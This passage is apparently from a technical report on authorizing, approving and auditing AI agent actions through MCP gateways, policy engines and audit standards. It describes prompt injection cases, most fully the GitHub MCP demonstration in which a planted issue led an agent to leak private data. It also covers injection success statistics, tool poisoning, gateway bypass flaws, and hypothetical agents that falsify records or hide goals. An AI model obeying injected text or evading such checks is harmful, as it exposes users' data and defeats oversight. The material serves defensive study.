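The third call is ambiguous. Northside Paper may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the invoice. The policy can detect the mismatch but can't determine which explanation is true. Without the line that compares accounts, it would have allowed the payment.

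A Rego policy could express the same conditions, but the Rego and Cedar engines can't run each other's policies. Even two systems that use Cedar may not be able to share a policy. ToolHive, Stacklok's software for running MCP servers, treats the tool as the resource when an agent calls it, according to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*. The resource in the policy above is the supplier, so ToolHive couldn't use that policy unchanged.

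### Asking a person first

The simplest form of approval is a prompt in the client before it sends a payment. To decide when to show one, a client can use tool annotations, which are a server's descriptions of its own tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) defines four such hints:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
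| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. But a malicious payment server could label `pay_invoice` read-only, and a client that relied on the label might skip the prompt. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company that needs a reliable prompt would do better to classify the tools itself.

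MCP's elicitation feature also lets a tool server ask the user a question through the client. The payment server could ask the manager whether Northside Paper's new account is correct, and she could accept or decline. The server can ask when it detects a problem, but it depends on the client to show the question and return her real answer. Elicitation also works only while the manager is there to answer.

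In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced the AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile, a working-group draft for approvals that take longer. The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold. In it, Nick Davis of the identity company Okta argues that agents need a proper way to respond to refusals, because today they try to work around them.

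Under the procedure in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), the decision point refuses the payment to the new account but indicates that somebody can approve it. The gateway submits a request and receives a task handle, an identifier it can use to check the request's progress. The manager can approve the next morning, even if the gateway has restarted since. The gateway then queries the decision point again and forwards the payment only if the decision point now permits it. If the company removed Northside Paper from its list overnight, the decision point would refuse the payment despite the approval. For the approval to have any effect, the Cedar policy would need a second rule that accepts an approved account.

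Under the draft, an approval is always tied to a particular subject, action and resource, but it is tied to details in the context only if the decision point marks them as relevant. In the request shown earlier, the amount and the account number are both in the context. If the decision point marks neither, the manager's approval of one new account could be used for a payment to another. McGuinness also leaves the approval screen to each product, so a manager may not see the old and new account numbers together.

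People may stop reading approval requests that come too often, as they do with repeated consent prompts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that could reduce the number of requests. Prudentia steers an agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Fewer requests would help only if people read the remaining ones carefully. For the changed account, the manager should also call Northside Paper on a number she already has, because the approval screen may only repeat the details on the fraudulent invoice.

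### Which parts have a common specification

Agentgateway connects to a policy service through an interface called ExtMCP. According to agentgateway (2026), version 1.3 introduced ExtMCP, which is modeled on an interface in Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. ExtMCP is agentgateway's own interface, so a company using an AuthZEN decision point behind it needs software to translate between the two.

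Envoy AI Gateway lets its authorization rules read a call's arguments, so the $500 limit could go directly in a rule. Google Cloud's Agent Gateway delegates authorization decisions to an external service, according to *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*. Because gateways differ, a company that changes gateways would probably have to rewrite its configuration, even if its Cedar policy stayed the same.

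The charter of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group describes existing proxies and gateways as largely non-interoperable. To reduce this problem, the group wants to add two types of interceptors to MCP: validators, which pass or fail a message, and mutators, which change it. Bloomberg (2026) presented the idea as an extension to the core specification. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a revised proposal replaced the November 2025 original in April 2026.

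| Part | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 | The question to a decision point and its answer | Final since January 2026 |
| COAZ and its MCP binding | Translating an MCP call into that question | Drafts, published in July 2026 |
| AuthZEN approval profile | Seeking approval after a refusal | Working-group draft since June 2026 |
| MCP interceptors | Attaching checks to MCP messages | Proposal with experimental software in April 2026 |
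| Tool annotations | A server's hints about its own tools | Part of MCP since March 2025 |
| Cedar and Rego | Writing the rules | Open-source languages that are not interchangeable |
| ExtMCP | Connecting agentgateway to a policy service | agentgateway's own interface |

### Research on checks before an action

The Cedar policy evaluates each payment separately and doesn't check where the account number came from. ToolFence, a research system described by Zhou and Zhang, checks the sources of sensitive arguments and keeps calls within a budget. It could refuse an account number that came from an email, even if the model treated it as genuine. Another research system, SEAgent, checks for suspicious patterns across an agent's interactions, so a suitable rule could catch the twenty payments of $499. These checks follow fixed rules and don't rely on the model's judgement, but they can't account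 for events that the monitor didn't observe.

Permitted calls that give the agent new powers are a harder case. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The payment is valid and the provider delivers the computer, but the delivery includes an administrator's credential. The purchase passes every check because none of them covers what the agent received. A spending limit also wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed one worker from enrolling four free ones under different aliases. Refunding a purchase doesn't necessarily cancel a credential that came with it.

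The design quarantines whatever the agent acquires. A separate component reads the provider's records to determine what the new resource can do, and the system then makes a fresh decision about whether to activate it. The agent receives a handle instead of the credential, and the system checks each protected use again.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 prepared sequences of events. It accepted all 20 safe ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, they connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The two safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start request.

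As with the tests of AIP, perfect scores on prepared cases mainly show that the code follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, but the proofs assume that every acquisition and protected use passes through their system and that the provider's records are authentic. Their distinction between approving a purchase and approving what it delivers is useful even when those assumptions fail. An ordinary gateway could apply it by withholding any credential in a tool's result until a second check approves it.

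### The cost of putting checks in one place

A gateway can also become a single point of failure. Red Hat (2025) describes a gateway that fetches API keys and personal access tokens from a vault for servers that don't support OAuth. An attacker who took it over could use every credential it can fetch, and an outage would stop every agent behind it.

Agentgateway has had serious flaws of its own. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three cases in which the gateway's view of a request differed from what the upstream service received:

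- When agentgateway translated tool calls into ordinary web requests, a tool's arguments could change other parts of the request, such as its path or headers. Three other gateways had the same flaw. Agentgateway fixed it in version 0.12.0.
- Some policies saw only the beginning of a large request, while the upstream service received all of it. An attacker could hide forbidden content behind padding. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole body fails when the body is too large. However, a `deny` rule that fails in this way still doesn't block the request, so Guan points operators to `allow` or `require` rules.
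- A client could open a session on a route that denied all traffic and reuse it on one that allowed everything. Agentgateway then applied the permissive policy while sending the call to the restricted server. Its advisory rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.4.0 fixed it, and clients that use MCP's July revision no longer have protocol sessions to reuse.

Configuration mistakes can have the same effect. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, earlier versions let every request through if the external authorization service was missing or misconfigured. The gateway now rejects those requests.

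Without a gateway, a company may have to put credentials in each agent's configuration and rely on each developer to write the checks. A gateway leaves fewer places to protect, but a break-in there does more damage. The company can limit that damage by using short-lived tokens where possible and giving the gateway a separate credential for each server. For invoices, refusing calls during an outage is safer, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent one. Baran adds that the company still needs a fallback, such as having people handle the work.

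The payment server and the bank should also enforce their own limits. If the payment server checks the $500 limit and the supplier list itself, an attacker who controls the gateway still can't use it to send $900 or pay an unlisted account.

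## What makes a record of an agent's actions believable to an outsider?

If a wrong payment or booking gets past every check, the people affected have to work out from the records what happened. Those records usually belong to the companies whose agents acted, and each company would rather not be at fault. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, gives an example in which a user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she may need to show which of the three agents was at fault.

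The airline's ordinary log would probably confirm that it sold a business-class ticket through the agency, which nobody disputes. She needs to know what each agent asked the next one to do. Suppose she had asked for an economy fare under $300:

| What the records show | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| Her agent asked the agency for a flight and left out the class and the price | Her own agent |
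| Her agent passed on both limits, but the agency's agent asked the airline for business class | The agency's agent |
| The agency's agent asked for economy, but the airline issued business class | The airline's agent |
| The agency and the airline have different versions of the request | Unclear until one of them can prove its version |

Ordinary logs are least useful in the last case, because either company could have edited its logs. If the user had only typed "cheap", even perfect records wouldn't show what price she would have accepted.

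### Four kinds of record and a shared identifier

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, every participant records its own part of the task, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on one observer for the whole story. They propose four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what passed between the user and her agent, such as her request and any approval or refusal. It can also cover conversations between agents.
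- A delegation record identifies who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints.
- An authorization transition record describes a change in permissions and what caused it, for example a user's approval or the expiry of a token.
- An action record describes an operation at the point where it took effect, such as the airline's booking system.

An audit context links these records. When the user's agent calls the agency, it sends an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the identities of the agent and the user. The agency's agent passes this context on to the airline, either in web headers or inside an access token. An auditor can later collect every record with the same task identifier and follow the references back to the user's request.

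Adapted to the flight, an action record could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:00:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "user-123"},
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "airline.example",
    "operation": "book_ticket"
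  },
  "delegation_chain":
    ["user-123", "personal-agent", "agency-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["flights.book"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-04T11:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

This record wouldn't settle the dispute because it doesn't show the class or the price. Like the calendar example it follows, it has no field for the details of the request or its outcome, and the scope `flights.book` covers both economy and business class. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders and leave the full data model to later specifications. A useful version would need the fare conditions in the delegation record and the request, or a hash of it, in the action record. The record lists the delegations, but the signed version stays in the access token, so an auditor who wants proof of the chain also needs the token.

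Authorization transition records matter when permissions change during a task. Suppose the economy seats sell out and the user approves a higher price at 10:02, but the agency's agent bought the ticket at 10:00. If the clocks agree, the records would show that the purchase came before the approval. Similarly, in Kühlewind and Birkholz's own samples, an agent with permission to write to the calendar creates an event at 10:00, but the user's approval of write access, under the same task identifier, is dated 10:02. The samples are only illustrations, but an auditor who found such records in a real case would have to ask how the agent got its permission.

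### What signatures, hash chains and outside logs prove

Anyone can type a record like the one above. If the agency signs it, an auditor can verify that someone with the agency's key approved that text and that nobody has altered it since. The airline can also keep a signed request as evidence if the agency later denies sending it. But the agency still has its key, so it can write a different record next week, put an old date on it and sign that too.

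A hash chain makes it harder to rewrite history. Each new fingerprint depends on the one before:

```text
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)
```

If the agency changes record 1, all three fingerprints change. An outsider who received h3 before the change will notice that the chain no longer matches it. If no outsider has a copy of h3, the agency can recompute the whole chain or cut off its last entries, and the result will look consistent.

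SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF framework, gives an outside service the job of holding that evidence. The IETF designed it for digital supply chains, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want to reuse it for agents. The agency's record would go through these steps:

1. The agency signs the record, or a statement that contains only its hash.
2. It submits the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against its own rules for registration.
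3. The service adds the statement to a log that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt.
4. The agency keeps the receipt with the record, and an auditor can verify it using the service's public key.

Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. Proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The service can't remove that record unnoticed, since the final value would change. But the service might still show one version of the log to the agency and another to the auditor. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest that anyone worried about a dishonest service should register records with several services and check that they agree.

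A receipt shows that the record existed when the service registered it, which may be well after the event. If the agency buys the ticket at 10:00 and registers its record at 18:00, it has eight hours in which it could falsify the record. The draft calls for registering consequential records before they leave the operator's environment, "or as soon as network conditions permit". This exception is sensible when a connection is broken, but it sets no deadline.

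Attestation provides evidence about how a record was made. In its strongest form, the machine that produces the record supplies evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. A separate verifier checks this evidence and issues a result that goes with the record. An auditor could then detect that the agency had replaced its recording software with a dishonest version. In the weakest form, the agency only signs its own claim. Kühlewind and Birkholz call both of these attestation, so an auditor has to find out which kind a record has.

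The draft isn't consistent about how much of this an operator must do. In one passage, an auditing system may use attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, while in another, every consequential record goes through both. Similarly, Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but they also allow the program that hosts an agent to record its actions, with registration in an outside log as one safeguard. Two companies could both claim to follow the architecture yet produce evidence of very different strength.

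### False records and missing ones

Suppose the agency's agent asks the airline for business class but writes "economy" in its own record. The agency can still sign that record, add it to a hash chain and register it within a second. Attestation might not help either, because unmodified software can accurately store a false statement from the agent.

The airline's record provides a check on the agent's account. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as it arrived, without relying on that account. If the agency signed its request and the airline kept it, the airline can show that the agency asked for business class. If the airline is lying, the agency's own signed copy proves what the agency wrote but not what the airline received. To prove what arrived, the agency would need a signed reply from the airline that includes a hash of the request. Matching records therefore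 works best when each side keeps something the other has signed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option in which agents send their records to each other's audit stores over the connection they already use. They warn that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would. But the airline would at least have a copy that the agency couldn't edit later. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (2026), another Internet-Draft, also has both parties record an interaction. For actions that involve no other party, it uses a signed hash chain, so nobody else has a record that could contradict the agent's.

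Missing records are harder to find than false ones. If the agency's agent buys two tickets and records only one, its hash chain is still intact and every receipt is valid. The airline's records would show both sales, but an auditor who searches them by task identifier could miss the second, because the agent might have used a new identifier or none. Since the architecture also has services tie each record to the agent's credential, the auditor could instead ask the airline for everything the agent did under that credential in the same week.

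This works only if the airline kept records and hands them over, and the auditor would miss a purchase from any company it didn't think to ask. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the case where a hostile service refuses to record what happened, or where the operators in every role collude. The company has a stronger check on payments, since money that left its account will appear on the bank statement whether or not the agent recorded the payment.

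### Debugging traces and a rival audit record

Many companies already collect detailed traces of their agents with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats for data about how software runs. Its conventions for AI systems include standard names for events such as a model call or tool use. A trace divides a task into spans, each with a start time, an end time and details such as the tool's name or an error. An engineer at the agency might see from the spans that the search for economy fares failed twice before the agent tried business class.

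Such a trace would explain the mistake better than most audit records could. But the traces are meant for the agency's engineers, and the conventions don't require signatures or an outside copy. Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. This is reasonable for finding common faults, but it doesn't help if they discarded the trace of the disputed booking. Recording prompts and tool arguments is optional because they can be large and sensitive, so the trace may also omit the user's $300 limit.

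An audit system could still reuse some of these tracing tools. Kühlewind and Birkholz think their audit context could build on the web standard for passing trace identifiers between services, though the standard would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for a session at an IETF meeting, lists OpenTelemetry as a potential place to implement the work.

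A rival draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), puts a single component in charge of the records. This component controls the agent's access to whatever it acts on, and it logs and signs what happens. When a session ends, the component must produce a signed summary before it confirms to anyone that the session has closed. The summary lists the agent's declared goals, the decisions on them, any referrals to a human and any missing justifications. No agent, application or person may suppress or edit the summary.

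Sato's design also acts while the agent is working. The agent declares what it intends to do, and the component compares each completed step with that declaration. If a step doesn't match, the component sends an alert and pauses the session until a human decides what to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit their architecture to review after the event. Their records might help the traveller get a refund, but they wouldn't stop the purchase. Sato's comparison might not stop it either, because it comes after the step, but it could stop the agent from going on to book a business-class hotel.

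The drawback of a single component is that an outsider has to trust whoever runs it. Sato defines three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the component is a library inside the application, which also manages the signing key, so a dishonest operator could modify the library and ignore the rule against suppression. Only the highest level requires attested hardware and registration in a SCITT log. Even then, the agency's component can't sign for what the airline received, so separate records from each side are the better starting point for disputes between companies. Within one company, Sato's approach has the advantage that the same component allows and records each action, so an agent with no other route can't act without being recorded.

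### What the law requires

Sato presents the design as a way to prove good governance to a regulator and discusses Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Other articles require providers and users of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Sato recommends at least twelve.

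The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require signatures, an outside log or any link between the records of different companies. An operator could comply with a log that it alone controls, so an outsider would still have reason to doubt it. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, which usually would not include an agent that books flights or pays invoices. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have worked on a separate standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A common format would make logs easier to compare but would not stop an operator from falsifying them.

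Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers company accounts, and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as financial laws that require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. They argue that traditional logs typically record a payment without linking it to its approval.

### What linked records reveal

Agent identifiers already create a privacy risk, and a record that connects a user's words to every later action adds to it. Flanagan is concerned about both the identifiers and the information that services would exchange to make agents traceable.

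The audit context can reveal a good deal even without the conversation. The airline would receive the identities or pseudonyms of everyone earlier in the chain, and the references between events would show how the agents had divided the work. The task identifier, like a shared agent identifier, would let services match their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use data from similar tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets for attack.

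One proposal for transparency logs is to register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere. The operator can then delete the content when it no longer needs it, even though the log keeps the hash forever. Hashing gives little protection to a short, predictable request, because an attacker can hash likely requests until one matches. Adding a long random value to the request before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret. The log entry still shows that some interaction took place and roughly when.

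The agency could also replace the names of earlier participants with an opaque identifier before it contacts the airline, and keep the mapping from identifier to names in its own audit store. It could also use a separate identifier for each service, or encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. With an opaque identifier, an auditor would need the agency's help to connect the airline's record to the user, and the agency may be the party at fault. If the agency had registered a hash of the mapping at the time, it could still withhold the mapping but couldn't change it.

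### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT published the first version of their draft in May 2026 and proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT. Birkholz (2026) circulated the planned charter on 20 May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The group would write an architecture, data models for the records, extensions to protocols such as OAuth, and deployment advice. It would not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks, so regulators and companies would still have to decide which actions need a record and how long to keep it.

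Other engineers quickly raised questions about scope. Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap with at least four existing groups, including those for OAuth and SCITT, and considered this both good and bad. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, wanted guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token instead of OAuth. The flight could easily involve such a step, and if the agency's agents share one API key, the airline's record is much less useful as a check.

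On 22 May, Kühlewind asked for a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to test interest in a new subject before forming a working group. Kühlewind expected about 100 participants, and Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request page lists the decision without a reason.

The draft's second version followed in September, and AUDIT got its session in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing, and three others were to present use cases: Jonathan Rosenberg, co-author of the AAuth draft for callers, on the consumer's side; Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services; and Nick Steele on auditing audio and text. The chairs set aside half an hour to debate the scope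 and charter, and ten minutes for questions to the room, which normally test whether people want a working group and would do the work.

The IETF's steering group must approve a charter before a working group can form, even if people at the meeting support it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September draft expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it.

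## What safety properties can these standards guarantee?

Audit records help after something has gone wrong, but before that a company has to rely on conditional guarantees. For the invoice agent, the main guarantee is that no payment outside the company's policy goes through, as long as every route to the company's money passes through a check, the check applies the right policy, and the keys are safe.

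Zhou and Zhang express the core of this guarantee as a subset rule. In simplified form, the rule is E ⊆ P, where P is the set of payments that the policy permits and E is the set that the tokens, gateways and servers actually let through. A system that refused every payment would satisfy this rule, as would one that paid every fraudulent bill the policy permitted.

### How the conditions fail

The first condition fails if the agent has another way to access the money, such as a bank password. It can also fail if an existing tool's behavior changes. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The gateway still checks every call, but each call now has an effect that nobody approved.

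A policy can be correct when the company writes it but lose its limits when the system issues a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records this accurately but issues a credential for sending any mail. The mail service receives only the credential, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. The same thing happens to the invoice agent if a $500 limit becomes the scope `payments:create` and no later check restores the limit.

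Policies also depend on the data they check. The Cedar rule described earlier compares the account number in a call with the one in the supplier records. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to change the record, the new account number will pass the check.

Someone who steals an agent's key can do whatever the agent can. Stealing the authorization server's signing key is worse, because the thief can issue a token for any employee and any scope, and every service that trusts the server will accept it. Sender constraints don't prevent this, because the thief can bind the token to their own key.

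Zhou and Zhang think a computer could check the subset rule under fairly narrow conditions. The policy and the tool descriptions must be in a restricted formal language, so a mission written in plain English would not qualify. The descriptions must also cover every effect a tool could have, and the agent must have no unmonitored way to act.

More specific guarantees have the same conditional form:

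| Property | Mechanism | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token for one service is useless at another | Audience binding | The authorization server names the right audience, and each service checks it | Somebody misuses the token at the intended service |
| A stolen token is useless without its key | DPoP, mutual TLS or signed requests | The key stays secret, and the service checks the proof | An attacker on the agent's machine uses the key there |
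| A sub-agent cannot exceed its parent's authority | Biscuit chains, or narrowing by the authorization server | The service enforces every condition, and the sub-agent has no other credentials | Several sub-agents together exceed a total, or one misuses what it has |
| Altered records are detectable | Signatures, hash chains and an outside log | An outsider holds an earlier copy or a receipt | The record was false from the start, or nobody made one |

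### A $480 payment that every check allows

Suppose a fraudster orders $480 of paper from Northside Paper, a supplier on the company's list. He sends the bill to the company in a forged email that appears to come from Northside, with his own order number as the payment reference. The invoice agent reads the email and pays, and Northside credits the money to the fraudster's order.

The agent's token has the right audience and scope, and the agent proves that it holds the key. The gateway's policy check passes because the supplier is approved, the account matches the one on file and the amount is below $500. The payment server has no record of this invoice number, so it doesn't detect a duplicate. The bank has no reason to object. Afterwards, a signed and registered audit record describes the payment accurately.

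The email needs only a plausible claim that the company owes $480, which a busy clerk might believe too, so even a model that ignored every injected instruction could make this payment. A rule that each invoice must match a purchase order would stop the payment, as long as the agent can't create purchase orders itself.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a comparable failure in real software. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected it to the Claude Desktop application through GitHub's official MCP server.

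Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one complaining that the project's author was not well known and asking for information from the author's other repositories. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone could read. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

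The user's account had permission for each of these calls. GitHub's tools were trustworthy and its server worked as designed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A company may approve each one separately and for good reasons, without noticing that one agent now has all three.

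Ordinary authorization could have prevented this leak if the user had given the agent a token for the public repository only. Invariant Labs recommends such limits, and a rule in its Guardrails product that restricts an agent to one repository per session. That rule would also block a legitimate request to compare two repositories. GitHub (2025) later began to scan tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. This blocks one serious kind of leak, but it would miss private information that doesn't look like a credential, such as a salary or a travel plan.

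### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through material such as emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

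The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. They also chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, such as marking an email about an important deadline as read. An agent that sorts mail needs permission to mark emails as read, so an authorization check would not block that action.

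Most later figures come from the developers' own tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
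| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | 31.5% of attempts, or 0.5% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21%, down from 3.77% | OpenAI |

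The tests differ too much to rank the models, but attack success rates have clearly fallen. An attacker who can keep trying, for example by sending more emails, still has an advantage. Single attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one success in 100 attempts occurred 63% of the time. That figure would have been 99% if the attempts had been independent, so some targets seem to resist repeated attacks.

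No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is impressive but not a guarantee. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that failed against 2.3% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Real attackers also look for the cases that testers missed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

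These rates don't carry over to tool poisoning, in which a malicious server puts instructions in a tool's description. The model relies on descriptions to use its tools, so it may be more likely to follow instructions there than in an email. Under ETDI, a proposed defence, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition. According to Zhou and Zhang, this establishes the tool's identity and declares the permissions it needs. A company could then detect changes to a description, but a dishonest provider could still sign a poisoned one.

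### What a permission check cannot know

A decision point gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. If a genuine $480 request and a forged one match in every field the policy covers, the decision point must allow both or refuse both. The company can add a field, such as a purchase order number, to separate more of the good requests from the bad ones, but it can't add one for whether the manager would want the payment, because nobody has asked her yet.

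Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them, as with the twenty payments of $499. In the GitHub case, reading a private file and opening a public pull request were each acceptable, but doing one after the other caused the leak.

A monitor that remembers earlier calls can refuse a forbidden sequence, but only if someone has thought to forbid it. One such system, Bounded Agents, tracks an agent's history and budget. Zhou and Zhang explain that its guarantee for combinations of actions assumes that the company has set adequate restrictions and that the system decides on one action at a time. Deciding on one action at a time serves the same purpose as the reservations in ChainIT's design.

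Agents can accidentally bypass simple safeguards against duplicate actions. Ordinary software retries a failed payment with the same identifier, so the service can recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by making a new plan. If it splits the $480 into two $240 payments with new identifiers, a duplicate check will miss them, and the company may pay twice.

Authorization also can't establish that the model shares the company's aims. Credentials show which agent is calling, and attestation can show that its code and model haven't changed, but neither reveals the model's goals. A model with a hidden preference for one supplier could pay that supplier's bills first and leave the others until they were overdue, without exceeding its permissions. Developers look for such preferences with other methods, but these have limits too. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures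 in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

A fixed limit has one advantage over those tests because it applies no matter why the agent misbehaves. The payment server rejects a $900 payment whether the model was tricked, made a mistake or had an aim of its own.

### What formal analyses have proved

Researchers have begun to test agent protocols with formal methods, in which a computer searches a mathematical model of a protocol for violations of a stated property. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues modelled MCP and four other protocols. Their software tried sequences of up to 12 operations and returned the shortest one that violated each property. Of the 45 checks on individual protocols, 35 failed.

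Some of the checks behind that number tested for protections that the protocols never required. For example, MCP failed one check because closing a session didn't revoke its credential, but the specification didn't require that. Zheng and colleagues count a failure as a breach of a protocol only if the protocol's text made the protection mandatory.

Their results for combinations of protocols are more worrying. They tested eight combinations against 43 security requirements, and 30 of the requirements failed. In an example based on a real demonstration, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. A hidden instruction in a web page causes the agent to read a private file through the second server and send the contents out through the first. Both servers work correctly, but no specification made any component responsible for ensuring that text from the web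 cannot authorize reading a private file and sending it elsewhere.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different organizations find each other and hand over tasks. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help turn the protocol's specification into a map of 37 states and 76 possible steps between them. They looked for attacks by parties who follow every rule and switch on every optional safeguard, and confirmed 11. In one, a client adds a task to another client's conversation, because the protocol doesn't tie a conversation to its owner. In another, an agent in the middle of a chain collects credentials, because the agents further along can't verify who made the original request.

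An A2A service could close the first gap by checking who owns each conversation, but the standard does not require this. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the text of the specification and did not test running systems. Manual review rejected about a quarter of the attacks their method proposed.

Payment protocols have been studied most thoroughly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four of them, including Google's AP2, in a program called Tamarin. Tamarin assumes an attacker who controls the network but can't break the cryptography, and it allows any number of simultaneous sessions. The paper also assumes that the agent may choose the wrong service, change the details or repeat a request, for any reason.

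Of 86 cases, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 46 that were already known or served as calibration, and the other 40 were new inconsistencies. In AP2's software, for instance, a different merchant with the same name and website can pass the check if the merchant a user has approved has no ID on file. In a draft for another protocol, a lost reply followed by a retry could count the same spending twice. For each new problem, they added the missing condition to the model and proved that the repaired version had the intended property. They also reproduced five of the findings about x402, a protocol for paying over the web, in all three implementations they tested.

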